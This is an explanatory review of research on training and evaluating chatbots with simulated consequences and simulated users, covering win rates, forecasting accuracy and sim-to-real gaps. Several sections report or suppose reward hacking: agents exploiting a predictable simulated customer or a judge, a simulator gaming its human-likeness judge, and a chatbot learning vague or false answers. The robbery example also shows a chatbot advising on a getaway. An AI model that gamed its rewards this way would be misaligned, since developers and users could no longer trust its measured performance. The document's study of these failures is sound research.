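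The question imitates the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015. Sun and colleagues left out names and dates to keep the model from recalling the real case, and they conclude that the projection matches what happened. But their simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was released in 2024, and software that detects emissions tests is probably distinctive enough to identify the scandal without a name. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the projection came from forecasting or from memory. The user's request also already describes cheating on a test, and the paper makes no other comparison with real events.

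An accurate projection doesn't guarantee a better answer. In another example, a user planning to rob a convenience store asks how long his cousin should wait in the car. The simulator's list of affected people reasonably included the police and local residents. In its rewritten answer, the chatbot urged the user to reconsider, then recommended making the cousin wait for the shortest possible time. Sun and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was too weak to use the feedback properly.

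### What the win rates measure

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts from each of three safety datasets. AdvBench contains openly harmful instructions, SafeRLHF covers 14 categories of harm, and WildGuardMix includes long stories that hide a harmful request. They asked GPT-4o, a larger model from the same developer as the simulator, which of two answers was better. They alternated the order of the answers to limit any preference for the first one.

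The two chatbots were Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open model, and GPT-4o-mini itself. Rewriting beat the strongest alternative, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. It also beat two simpler methods, reasoning step by step before answering and choosing the best of several answers. The trained chatbot was compared with self-refinement and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces people's ratings with a language model's. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

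| Chatbot | Rival method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, rewriting | Debate | 92 / 2 | 76 / 14 | 54 / 25 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rewriting | Debate | 99 / 0 | 61 / 18 | 50 / 39 | 70 |
| Vicuna, after training | Self-refinement | 33 / 6 | 57 / 11 | 36 / 21 | 42 |
| Vicuna, after training | RLAIF | 33 / 3 | 72 / 6 | 42 / 17 | 49 |

The paper's main result, an average win rate of more than 70 per cent against the strongest baseline, comes from using a projection to rewrite answers. A trained chatbot answers without a projection, and its average win rate was 42 or 49 per cent, with many ties. It still won more often than it lost on every set, so training preserved some of the benefit.

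AdvBench raises the rewriting averages considerably. Its prompts ask for obviously harmful things, so a model can win with a plain refusal, without predicting any social consequences. Without AdvBench, the averages against debate fall to 65 per cent for Vicuna and about 56 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. On WildGuardMix, GPT-4o-mini's lead of 50 to 39 could be due to chance, since there were only 100 prompts.

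When Vicuna was the chatbot, its feedback came from GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. Some of Vicuna's improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o-mini's safety training rather than its forecasts. In the second row of the table, GPT-4o-mini is both the chatbot and the simulator, so it lacks this advantage, and the rewritten responses still win more often than they lose.

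A separate test, closer to the paper's aim, consists of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. Sun and colleagues report that projection improved the detection of this harm by more than 20 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, a language model drafted their possible consequences, and human annotators checked the drafts and then assigned the labels. A chatbot could therefore score well by predicting the same harms as another language model. If all 100 prompts are labelled harmful, as the description suggests, a chatbot that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score.

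Sun and colleagues also classified the errors they found in the projections. Of these errors, 71.6 per cent were events that did not follow causally from the one before, and only 1.4 per cent were factual errors. The paper gives no overall error rate. A reader can find the causal errors by checking whether a projection makes sense, but a coherent projection can still be a wrong forecast.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

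To evaluate an answer, a simulator has to predict the answer's effect. Experiments measure effects by comparing people who receive an intervention with people who don't, so their results can be used to test simulators' predictions. However, the intervention is usually a policy or a message rather than a chatbot's advice.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of language models' accuracy. Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results, without internet access. She used only papers first released after each model's reported training or knowledge cutoff, and searched for earlier disclosures of their findings. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

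The next table covers the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The score is the average squared error, with errors measured in standard deviations of the outcome, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
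| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47 per cent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is about half a point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75 to 83 per cent of the time.

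These conditions are much more favourable than those Sun and colleagues gave their simulator. The plans specified the intervention, the population and the outcome, whereas projecting social consequences requires choosing which outcomes to consider. Vivalt also selected studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict. She did not ask human forecasters the same questions. Her results combine different follow-up periods, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the length of the follow-up. No model had to predict a chain of events.

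Earlier models did better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. The economist Steve Bickley points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

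*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, by Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 experiments from the economics literature. The model may have seen some of these results, since the experiments had been published. Its predictions were less reliable on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which projections of social harm would often involve.

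### Realistic people, wrong effects

The least favourable evidence comes from tests of three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, which Sun and colleagues used as their simulator. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, gave the models profiles of 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policy and willingness to do a task that plants trees. The experiment had already taken place, so the models were not forecasting events after their training.

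On scales of 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24 to 26 points, about the same as those of two standard regressions. But their predictions of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to real responses, but the comparison still shows that a model can roughly match a regression at predicting individual responses while making errors about twice as large when predicting how interventions change behaviour.

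Making the simulated people more realistic sometimes made predictions of intervention effects less accurate. Li and Ji added the real responses of six similar participants to each prompt. This reduced the error on individual responses but increased the error on intervention effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error on the effects grew from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A developer who chose a prompt only for its accuracy on individual responses would have chosen this prompt.

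Language models can also be trained on real data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the models hadn't seen, the best one matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than it had before this training. This shows that its answers became more realistic, but Li and Ji's results are a reason to test the predicted effects separately.

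### Biases to expect in a projection

A language model may predict what makes a plausible story rather than what is likely, for example that people act on their beliefs when they often don't. In Li and Ji's human data, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with planting trees (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, and rose to 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values to beliefs to actions. Although this prompt exaggerated the link between belief and action, it reduced the errors on intervention effects in most cases.

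The search for social consequences probably strengthens this tendency, because it generates events that could follow and then favours severe ones. The most likely outcome of advice is often that nothing much happens, but that outcome gives the chatbot no reason to rewrite its answer. The method may exaggerate harm for this reason, but this is a conjecture, since Sun and colleagues did not compare how often events were projected with how often they really occur. They do acknowledge that the method does not properly model the uncertainty of events.

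Projections may also miss the combined effect of many users. Each projection starts from one answer to one person, but a deployed chatbot may give the same advice to millions. In the loan example, the older car costs $5,000, but the price would rise if the chatbot sent thousands of borrowers to look for one. The simulator could include a price rise in its story, but it has no count of users or cars from which to calculate it. No experiment in the paper tests this, so the size of the problem is unknown.

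Simulating many users together would not necessarily solve the problem, because groups of language models can behave differently from groups of people. Fixed networks of neighbours can stabilise cooperation among people, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that they fail to do so among language models.

The simulator's values can influence which harms it predicts. Sun and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need to share human values because it only predicts events. But in their procedure it also rates severity and describes how the affected groups feel, and a language model chooses those groups. A simulator that gave little weight to privacy might correctly predict that an employer will read its workers' messages but rate the event as low in severity. The paper's experiments don't test whether the simulator needs to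 share human values, because the one they use, GPT-4o-mini, already had safety training.

There is better evidence that accuracy depends on who is affected. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted the responses of white and Republican Americans somewhat more accurately than those of other groups. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports lower accuracy for field experiments on gender or in non-Western settings. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A projection must capture interactions to show, for example, that a drug programme will help most older people but harm the poorest. That these weaknesses change which harms the simulator lists is again a conjecture. Developers could test it by running the same answers through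 several simulators.

The simulator ran before training began, as in the shop experiment, so Sun and colleagues' chatbot had little opportunity to exploit any of these biases. If developers instead turned the severity labels into a reward and let the chatbot keep producing new answers, it might learn to give vague advice, because an answer that recommends nothing gives the simulator few events to project.

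### An imperfect projection or none

Sun and colleagues argue that people also imagine consequences before they act, often with limited experience, and that a language model has learned from more experience than any single person. On this view, even an inexact projection is useful if it brings up a risk that the chatbot would otherwise have ignored, as in the emissions example.

Doing without a projection amounts to forecasting that the answer will have no further consequences. Vivalt's comparison supports Sun and colleagues on this point, since every model she tested beat the forecast of no effect. Exaggeration can cancel that advantage, because if the real effect is 1, a forecast of 2 is as far off as a forecast of 0, although it gets the direction right.

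False alarms also matter because they can spoil useful answers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions would lead to harmful advice, and a simulator flags 8 of them along with about 99 of the 990 harmless questions. The chatbot then avoids 8 harmful answers and spoils 99 useful ones, so the projection is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful answer is worth more than keeping about 12 useful ones. Sun and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

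A related method suggests that false alarms don't have to increase. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) trained two models on written reasoning about consequences, then tested them on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The share of these questions answered rose from 65.6 to 70.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 70.7 to 67.9 per cent for Mistral-7B.

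## Assistants rewarded through simulated conversations

Checking a prediction of what a user will type next takes minutes, rather than the years needed to check a forecast of how society will change. Developers who train an assistant with a user simulator can also test whether real people prefer the finished assistant. In one such test, people who wrote documents with the trained assistant were more satisfied than those who used the untrained one. In another, however, training with a role-playing language model brought no measurable benefit, while training with a simulator built from real users' messages did.

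### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

RLHF usually scores each reply on its own. A clarifying question solves nothing yet, so it tends to score lower than an answer that looks complete, even one based on a wrong guess about what the user wants. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a reply by the conversations it leads to.

Let h be the conversation up to the user's latest message, m the assistant's reply, f a possible continuation and g the user's goal. The *multiturn-aware reward* is

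MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R(h, m, f | g) ],

which is the average score R of the whole conversation over the continuations that could follow the reply.

To estimate this average, the assistant talks to a user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, instructed to play a user with goal g. Each reply gets three simulated continuations of at most two further turns, and its reward is the mean of their scores. The short horizon saves computing time and gives prediction errors fewer turns in which to compound. Wu and colleagues tried one, two and three turns and chose two as a compromise between performance and computing time.

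The score of a conversation has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score.

- The task score compares the latest solution in the conversation with a reference. A program has to pass its tests, a maths answer has to be right, and a document should resemble a target article.
- The second part is a penalty for the text the user has to read and write. For code and maths λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.5 and the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which are longer, λ is 0.0001.
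- The judge is another language model, which rates from 0 to 1 how engaging the assistant was.

The reference solution is real, so a simulated user cannot make a faulty program pass its tests. But what the simulated user says during the conversation affects which program gets tested.

### A question that beats an answer

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library. The user doesn't say whether to keep capital letters or common words such as "the". The untrained assistant immediately writes code that converts everything to lower case and removes the common words. The simulated user objects later, but the final program still fails. The trained assistant first asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and its final program passes every test.

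Wu and colleagues scored these two first replies with several rewards. A helpfulness judge rated the immediate code, which looked more complete, above the question. Both replies scored 0 on the task alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored slightly higher than the code when the reward also included the length penalty and the engagement score, and much higher when it included two simulated turns.

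Invented figures show how the formula produces this result.

| First reply | Continuations with a working program | Judge's score | Average tokens | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code at once | 1 of 3 | 0.4 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Clarifying question | 3 of 3 | 0.8 | 800 | 0.4 | 1.40 |

The question scores higher because the simulated user answers it. In document tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is prompted to make vague requests at first, then give the necessary details when the assistant asks for them. It also has the finished target document, so it always has an answer, whereas a real user may not know which tokenizer they need.

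### Tests with simulated users

Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant. They compared it before and after training, and also tried the original model with a prompt that encourages clarifying questions. The table gives the results for the version trained with online DPO, which keeps generating new conversations during training.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
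| Documents: similarity to the target article (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The trained model's task performance was on average 18.5 per cent higher than the prompted model's, and its interactivity was 46.3 per cent higher. The absolute gains on the tasks were small. On 200 maths problems, the trained model got 33 right and the prompted model 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

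The large gains in interactivity are weaker evidence than they seem. The scores came from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all relevant questions. The training reward already included a score for engagement, so the gains partly show that the assistant learned what it was rewarded for. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and the test.

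Training on code problems also changed how the assistant handled questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It became better at noticing ambiguity, asking for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent. But it also asked for clarification more often when none was needed, answering only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

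### A study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Each person worked with the untrained, the prompted or the trained assistant, without knowing which.

People using the trained assistant were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those using the untrained one and took 10.4 per cent less time. About 57 per cent of them gave their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39 per cent of the untrained group. They also took 15.6 per cent less time than people using the prompted assistant, which some found repetitive. Some users of the trained assistant still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

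The study is good evidence that the whole training procedure helped real writers, at least by their own account. It is weaker evidence for the simulated continuations in particular, because it included no assistant trained on immediate rewards for comparison. The procedure also began with conversations in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, played the assistant, so some of what people liked may have come from imitating it.

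### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely user simulators resemble people. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or an online shop. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the same customers, with three conversations per task, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

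They looked for differences in how customers phrase things, how much information they give at once, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. The table gives one or two examples of each. UserLM-8B is a model fine-tuned to write like real chatbot users.

| Kind of difference | Measure | Simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Polite turns | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% |
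| Communication style | Short turns | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% |
| Information | Details such as order numbers, per turn | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 2.6 |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 7.3% |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that switch to another approach | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 8.4% |

A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one asks for help with a return and gives only a first name. Simulated customers often respond to an agent's mistake by politely suggesting another way to proceed, whereas real customers are more likely to blame the agent.

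Zhou and colleagues' measurements are rough. They used word lists to measure politeness and uncertainty, and they counted reactions to errors over all turns, including those where the agent had made no error. The participants were also playing a role, and may have been more patient than people whose own flights were at stake.

The agent solved 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people. It solved more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. It solved fewer with the four simulators fine-tuned for human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

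The study also combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in CollabLLM, scored 72.1. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably better simulators. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

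Simulators are also unreliable as raters. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness far higher than people did, by 55 per cent of the scale, but its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly stricter than theirs. τ-bench's automatic reward, which checks the final state of the database, also disagreed with people, who judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

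### What an over-cooperative user teaches

Zhou and colleagues didn't train an assistant, so they didn't measure how these differences affect learning. But an over-cooperative simulated customer would probably distort training, because its cooperation raises the scores of some replies more than others.

Suppose solving the task is worth 1 and asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1 for the time it takes. When the user has left out a detail, an assistant that answers immediately guesses it correctly 60 per cent of the time. Once the assistant knows the detail, it always succeeds. A user who doesn't answer the question gives up, and the task fails.

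| User | Immediate answer | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, gives every detail at once | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Simulated, omits a detail but always answers | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Real and patient, omits a detail, answers nine times in ten | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Real and impatient, omits a detail, answers half the time | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An assistant trained with the first simulated user learns never to ask clarifying questions, which is wrong for patient people who leave things out, while one trained with the second learns to ask every time, which drives impatient people away. Both simulated users are too helpful, but in different ways, so a developer has to know how a simulator is too helpful to predict which mistake the assistant will learn.

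If a cooperative simulated customer calmly works around a wrong answer, the assistant loses little reward for giving it and gets no practice with the terse or angry message a real customer would send. The assistant may also learn tricks that work only on one particular simulator.

### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested these effects by training assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. Every assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and all the simulators came from a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each conversation had up to five user messages, and the same two judge models scored it when it finished.

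- The basic role-player gets a goal and an instruction to act like a human user, the most common way to build a user simulator.
- A second role-player starts from a real user's first message and invents the rest.
- A third has a randomly chosen personality in its instructions, such as an impatient one.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned from users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

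Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, where three other language models checked each reply against a list of requirements. They also had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. For at least five turns, each person picked the better reply and continued from there. This study included only the untrained assistant and those trained with the basic role-player or the fine-tuned simulator.

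The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, followed by how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

| Simulator used in training | Score with that simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 86.8 | 78.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-player with personality | 83.8 | 80.3 | 61.3% | – |
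| Fine-tuned on real messages | 82.5 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-player as the user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5 to 54.9 per cent. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant in 58.1 per cent of comparisons (54.3 to 61.8) and beat the one trained with the role-player in 57.3 per cent (53.4 to 61.1).

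The scores in the second column rank the four assistants in the opposite order to their WildBench results. These scores aren't comparable with one another, because a cooperative user makes any assistant look good. But a developer who picked the assistant with the highest training score would have chosen the worst of the four on WildBench, as in the fireball game.

The same two judges scored every assistant in training, including the one people preferred, so faults in the judges alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The assistants trained with the role-player did worse as soon as they faced less predictable users. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained on real first messages also fell further behind as conversations grew longer. Its training had included no realistic follow-ups.

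Using a larger model improved only the fine-tuned simulator. When Suh and colleagues rebuilt the role-player with personality on newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained with it showed no statistically significant improvement on WildBench. When they enlarged the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, its assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant rose from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent. A stronger language model probably writes more fluent messages, but real users' messages are often not fluent.

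### How far realism explains the result

In the one comparison that Suh and colleagues made with people, the more realistic simulator produced the better assistant. Only language models evaluated the intermediate steps, such as adding personalities. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because its tasks come from the same source as the simulator's training data, although the conversations were separate. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

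The gain may also come from variety rather than realism. The fine-tuned simulator withholds information and writes ambiguous messages, so the assistant has to handle more kinds of users. An equally varied but unrealistic simulator might teach some of the same skills. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

On WildBench, the advantage was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more requirements than the basic role-player's assistant. The difference was not significant in maths and coding. Those tasks usually have a right answer, and training with a better simulated user doesn't make a small model better at finding it. The study with people covered only writing, where the effect was probably strong.

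CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, but people preferred its assistant. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant and a different role-player, compared solutions with real references, and started from conversations with GPT-4o. They also had each person rate a single assistant, while Suh and colleagues asked people to choose between two replies.

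Suh and colleagues modelled their successful simulator on UserLM, yet in the customer-service study UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index of human likeness, below GPT-4o's 71.2. But a τ-bench customer has to keep to a detailed script about flights or orders, while a WildChat user only needs a general aim. A simulator can be realistic in open conversation but unrealistic as an airline customer, so developers have to test it on the task they will use it for.

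The fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Users may react differently to a newer assistant, and training changes the assistant further. Suh and colleagues partly checked for this problem with a second simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations with other models. The assistant trained with the first simulator still scored highest, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. For larger changes, they suggest short rollouts from real conversations, penalties for uncertain predictions, and retraining the simulator as the assistant improves. Developers of game and robot simulators already use these remedies.

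### Training simulators to pass as human

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce the message a user wrote, although the same user could have written many others. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the simulator itself as the policy, rewarding it for messages that a judge cannot distinguish from the real user's.

The judge, a large language model, sees some of the user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated message does. The reward is

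r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, where the judge favours neither message, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a simulated message that looks much more human than a real one has probably exploited the judge, as they had seen happen in preliminary experiments. The simulator gets no extra reward for scoring above 5, but it can still exploit the judge's weaknesses to reach a 5.

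A different language model judged the simulator in one test, and in the other, 360 people had to pick the real message from pairs of one real and one simulated message. Both tests used chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions. The table shows how often people picked the simulated message, so 50 per cent means they couldn't tell the difference.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
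| Reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward significantly improved on fine-tuning alone in both settings. People found it better than the similarity reward only in chat, where they also mistook the simulated message for the real one more often than chance (interval 52 to 62 per cent). This could be a warning sign, by the reasoning behind the cap. The simulator may have learned which features people associate with human writing, such as a casual tone, and may use them more than the real user does.

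People confirmed that the messages look human, but each test covered only one message, and Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with this simulator. A simulated borrower could sound natural in every message and still accept advice that the real borrower would refuse, and an assistant's reward depends on such decisions.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

In Suh and colleagues' experiments, one model played the user and others judged the conversation. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) combined the two roles in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Before each new message, their simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply. The evaluation includes a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5, and it records whether the assistant followed the instructions and whether the user will criticise, praise or just continue. The average rating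 over the conversation can then serve as the assistant's reward.

WildChat contains users' messages but not their opinions of the replies. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer an evaluation for each turn, then fine-tuned the simulators on about 130,000 conversations with these evaluations added. The simulators therefore learned Gemini's guesses about users' opinions.

They compared the simulated ratings with people's ratings of an assistant in 909 real conversations, in which it tutored maths or helped with a document. Ratings from a simulator with 4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only given a prompt. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, a difference that was not significant. Even a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

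Naous and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different simulators and rewards. They measured the benefit to the assistant only by having another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, count how many WildBench requirements each version satisfied.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
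| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

Every trained version scored much higher than the untrained assistant, but the versions differed from one another by less than 2 points, and repeated tests of the same assistant varied by up to 1 point. Gemini also wrote the evaluations from which the best simulator learned, so part of that simulator's small lead may reflect Gemini's preferences. The clearer gain is that training without a separate judge needed less than half the computation.

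The simulators rank in the same order as in Suh and colleagues' results, but the gap is much smaller. When a separate judge gave the reward, a simulator fine-tuned on real messages added 0.8 points over a prompted one. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, which used larger simulators and a larger assistant, the gain was 3.8 to 7.9 points, depending on the role-player.

A simulator that rates responses as users do will also overlook the faults that users overlook. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only faults that a user could notice, such as wrong formatting or an ignored instruction. Its ratings are therefore foresight feedback, the same kind that taught the shopping chatbot to make false claims.

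## Agents that learn the habits of a simulated user

In most of the experiments with simulated users, a language-model judge scored at least part of the conversation, so the assistant could gain reward from the judge's mistakes. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents without a judge, using an exact comparison of two databases to set the reward. Late in training, one agent nevertheless got worse with an unfamiliar simulated customer, while its results with the one it practised on stayed high.

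### A reward without a judge

Each training task consists of a company's rules, a description of what the customer wants, and two copies of a database, one with the records before the conversation and one with the records as they should be afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, plays the customer and gets the description. The agent gets the rules and tools to look up, add and change records.

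Let D be the number of differences between the current database and the target, and D₀ the number at the start. The agent's progress is

P = 1 − min(D, D₀) / D₀.

Changing one record counts as two differences, because the old version appears in only one database and the new version only in the other. A task that requires changes to two records therefore starts with four differences (D₀ = 4). The first correct change raises progress, P, from 0 to 0.5, and a wrong change to a third record would lower it to 0 again. The task succeeds only if the two databases match exactly. The training algorithm compares the final results of several conversations about the same task and penalises any step that reduced progress or broke a rule.

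No persuasive message can change this count. But the simulated customer's replies influence which records the agent changes, and the customer can end the conversation. The reward therefore measures the records exactly but still depends on a prediction of what a customer would say.

### Two temperatures

Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen-32B on part of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. As in the fireball game, a higher temperature makes the simulator more random. At 0.1, it gives nearly the same reply whenever it receives the same conversation.

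Zeng and colleagues tested both agents at intervals on τ²-Bench, the successor to the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used to compare simulated customers with people. A language model plays the customer here too. It was DeepSeek-V3.2 in one set of tests and GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with, in another.

The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward, and sooner. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, its scores stayed high until the end of training. With GPT-4.1, its scores rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps, then dropped sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually passed the other agent's.

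The higher training reward alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The decline with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, since that customer didn't become more difficult during training. The later training steps made the agent perform worse with GPT-4.1 but not with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from the simulator. They don't show such a conversation, but it could go like this invented example. A customer wants to exchange a kettle for a larger one in steel, or in white if steel is sold out. Whenever the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", the low-temperature simulator repeats every condition in its description, so the agent learns to ask this question and never asks about colours. When GPT-4.1 plays the customer, it answers "Yes, please", and the agent orders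 the wrong kettle.

Every training reward in this example is correct, because the database contains the right order at the end. The error is in the simulator's prediction of how a customer answers, so developers could not correct it by improving the scoring rule.

### Limits of the comparison

The result comes from one comparison, and Zeng and colleagues give no figures for the size of the decline or for the variation between training runs. A second pair of runs might show a smaller difference or none.

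A low-temperature simulated customer produces fewer kinds of conversation, so the agent may have become used to a narrow range of replies and lost some ability to deal with others, without having found any particular trick. The curves would look the same if it had found one, so someone would have to read the late conversations to tell which explanation is right.

GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, and its habits may resemble those of DeepSeek-V3.2. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that the simulated user in τ²-Bench is given the full task. Suh and colleagues add that the original τ-bench uses a role-playing language model, a type of simulator known to behave unrealistically. An agent could do well with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 by relying on a habit they share, and how either agent would do with people is unknown.

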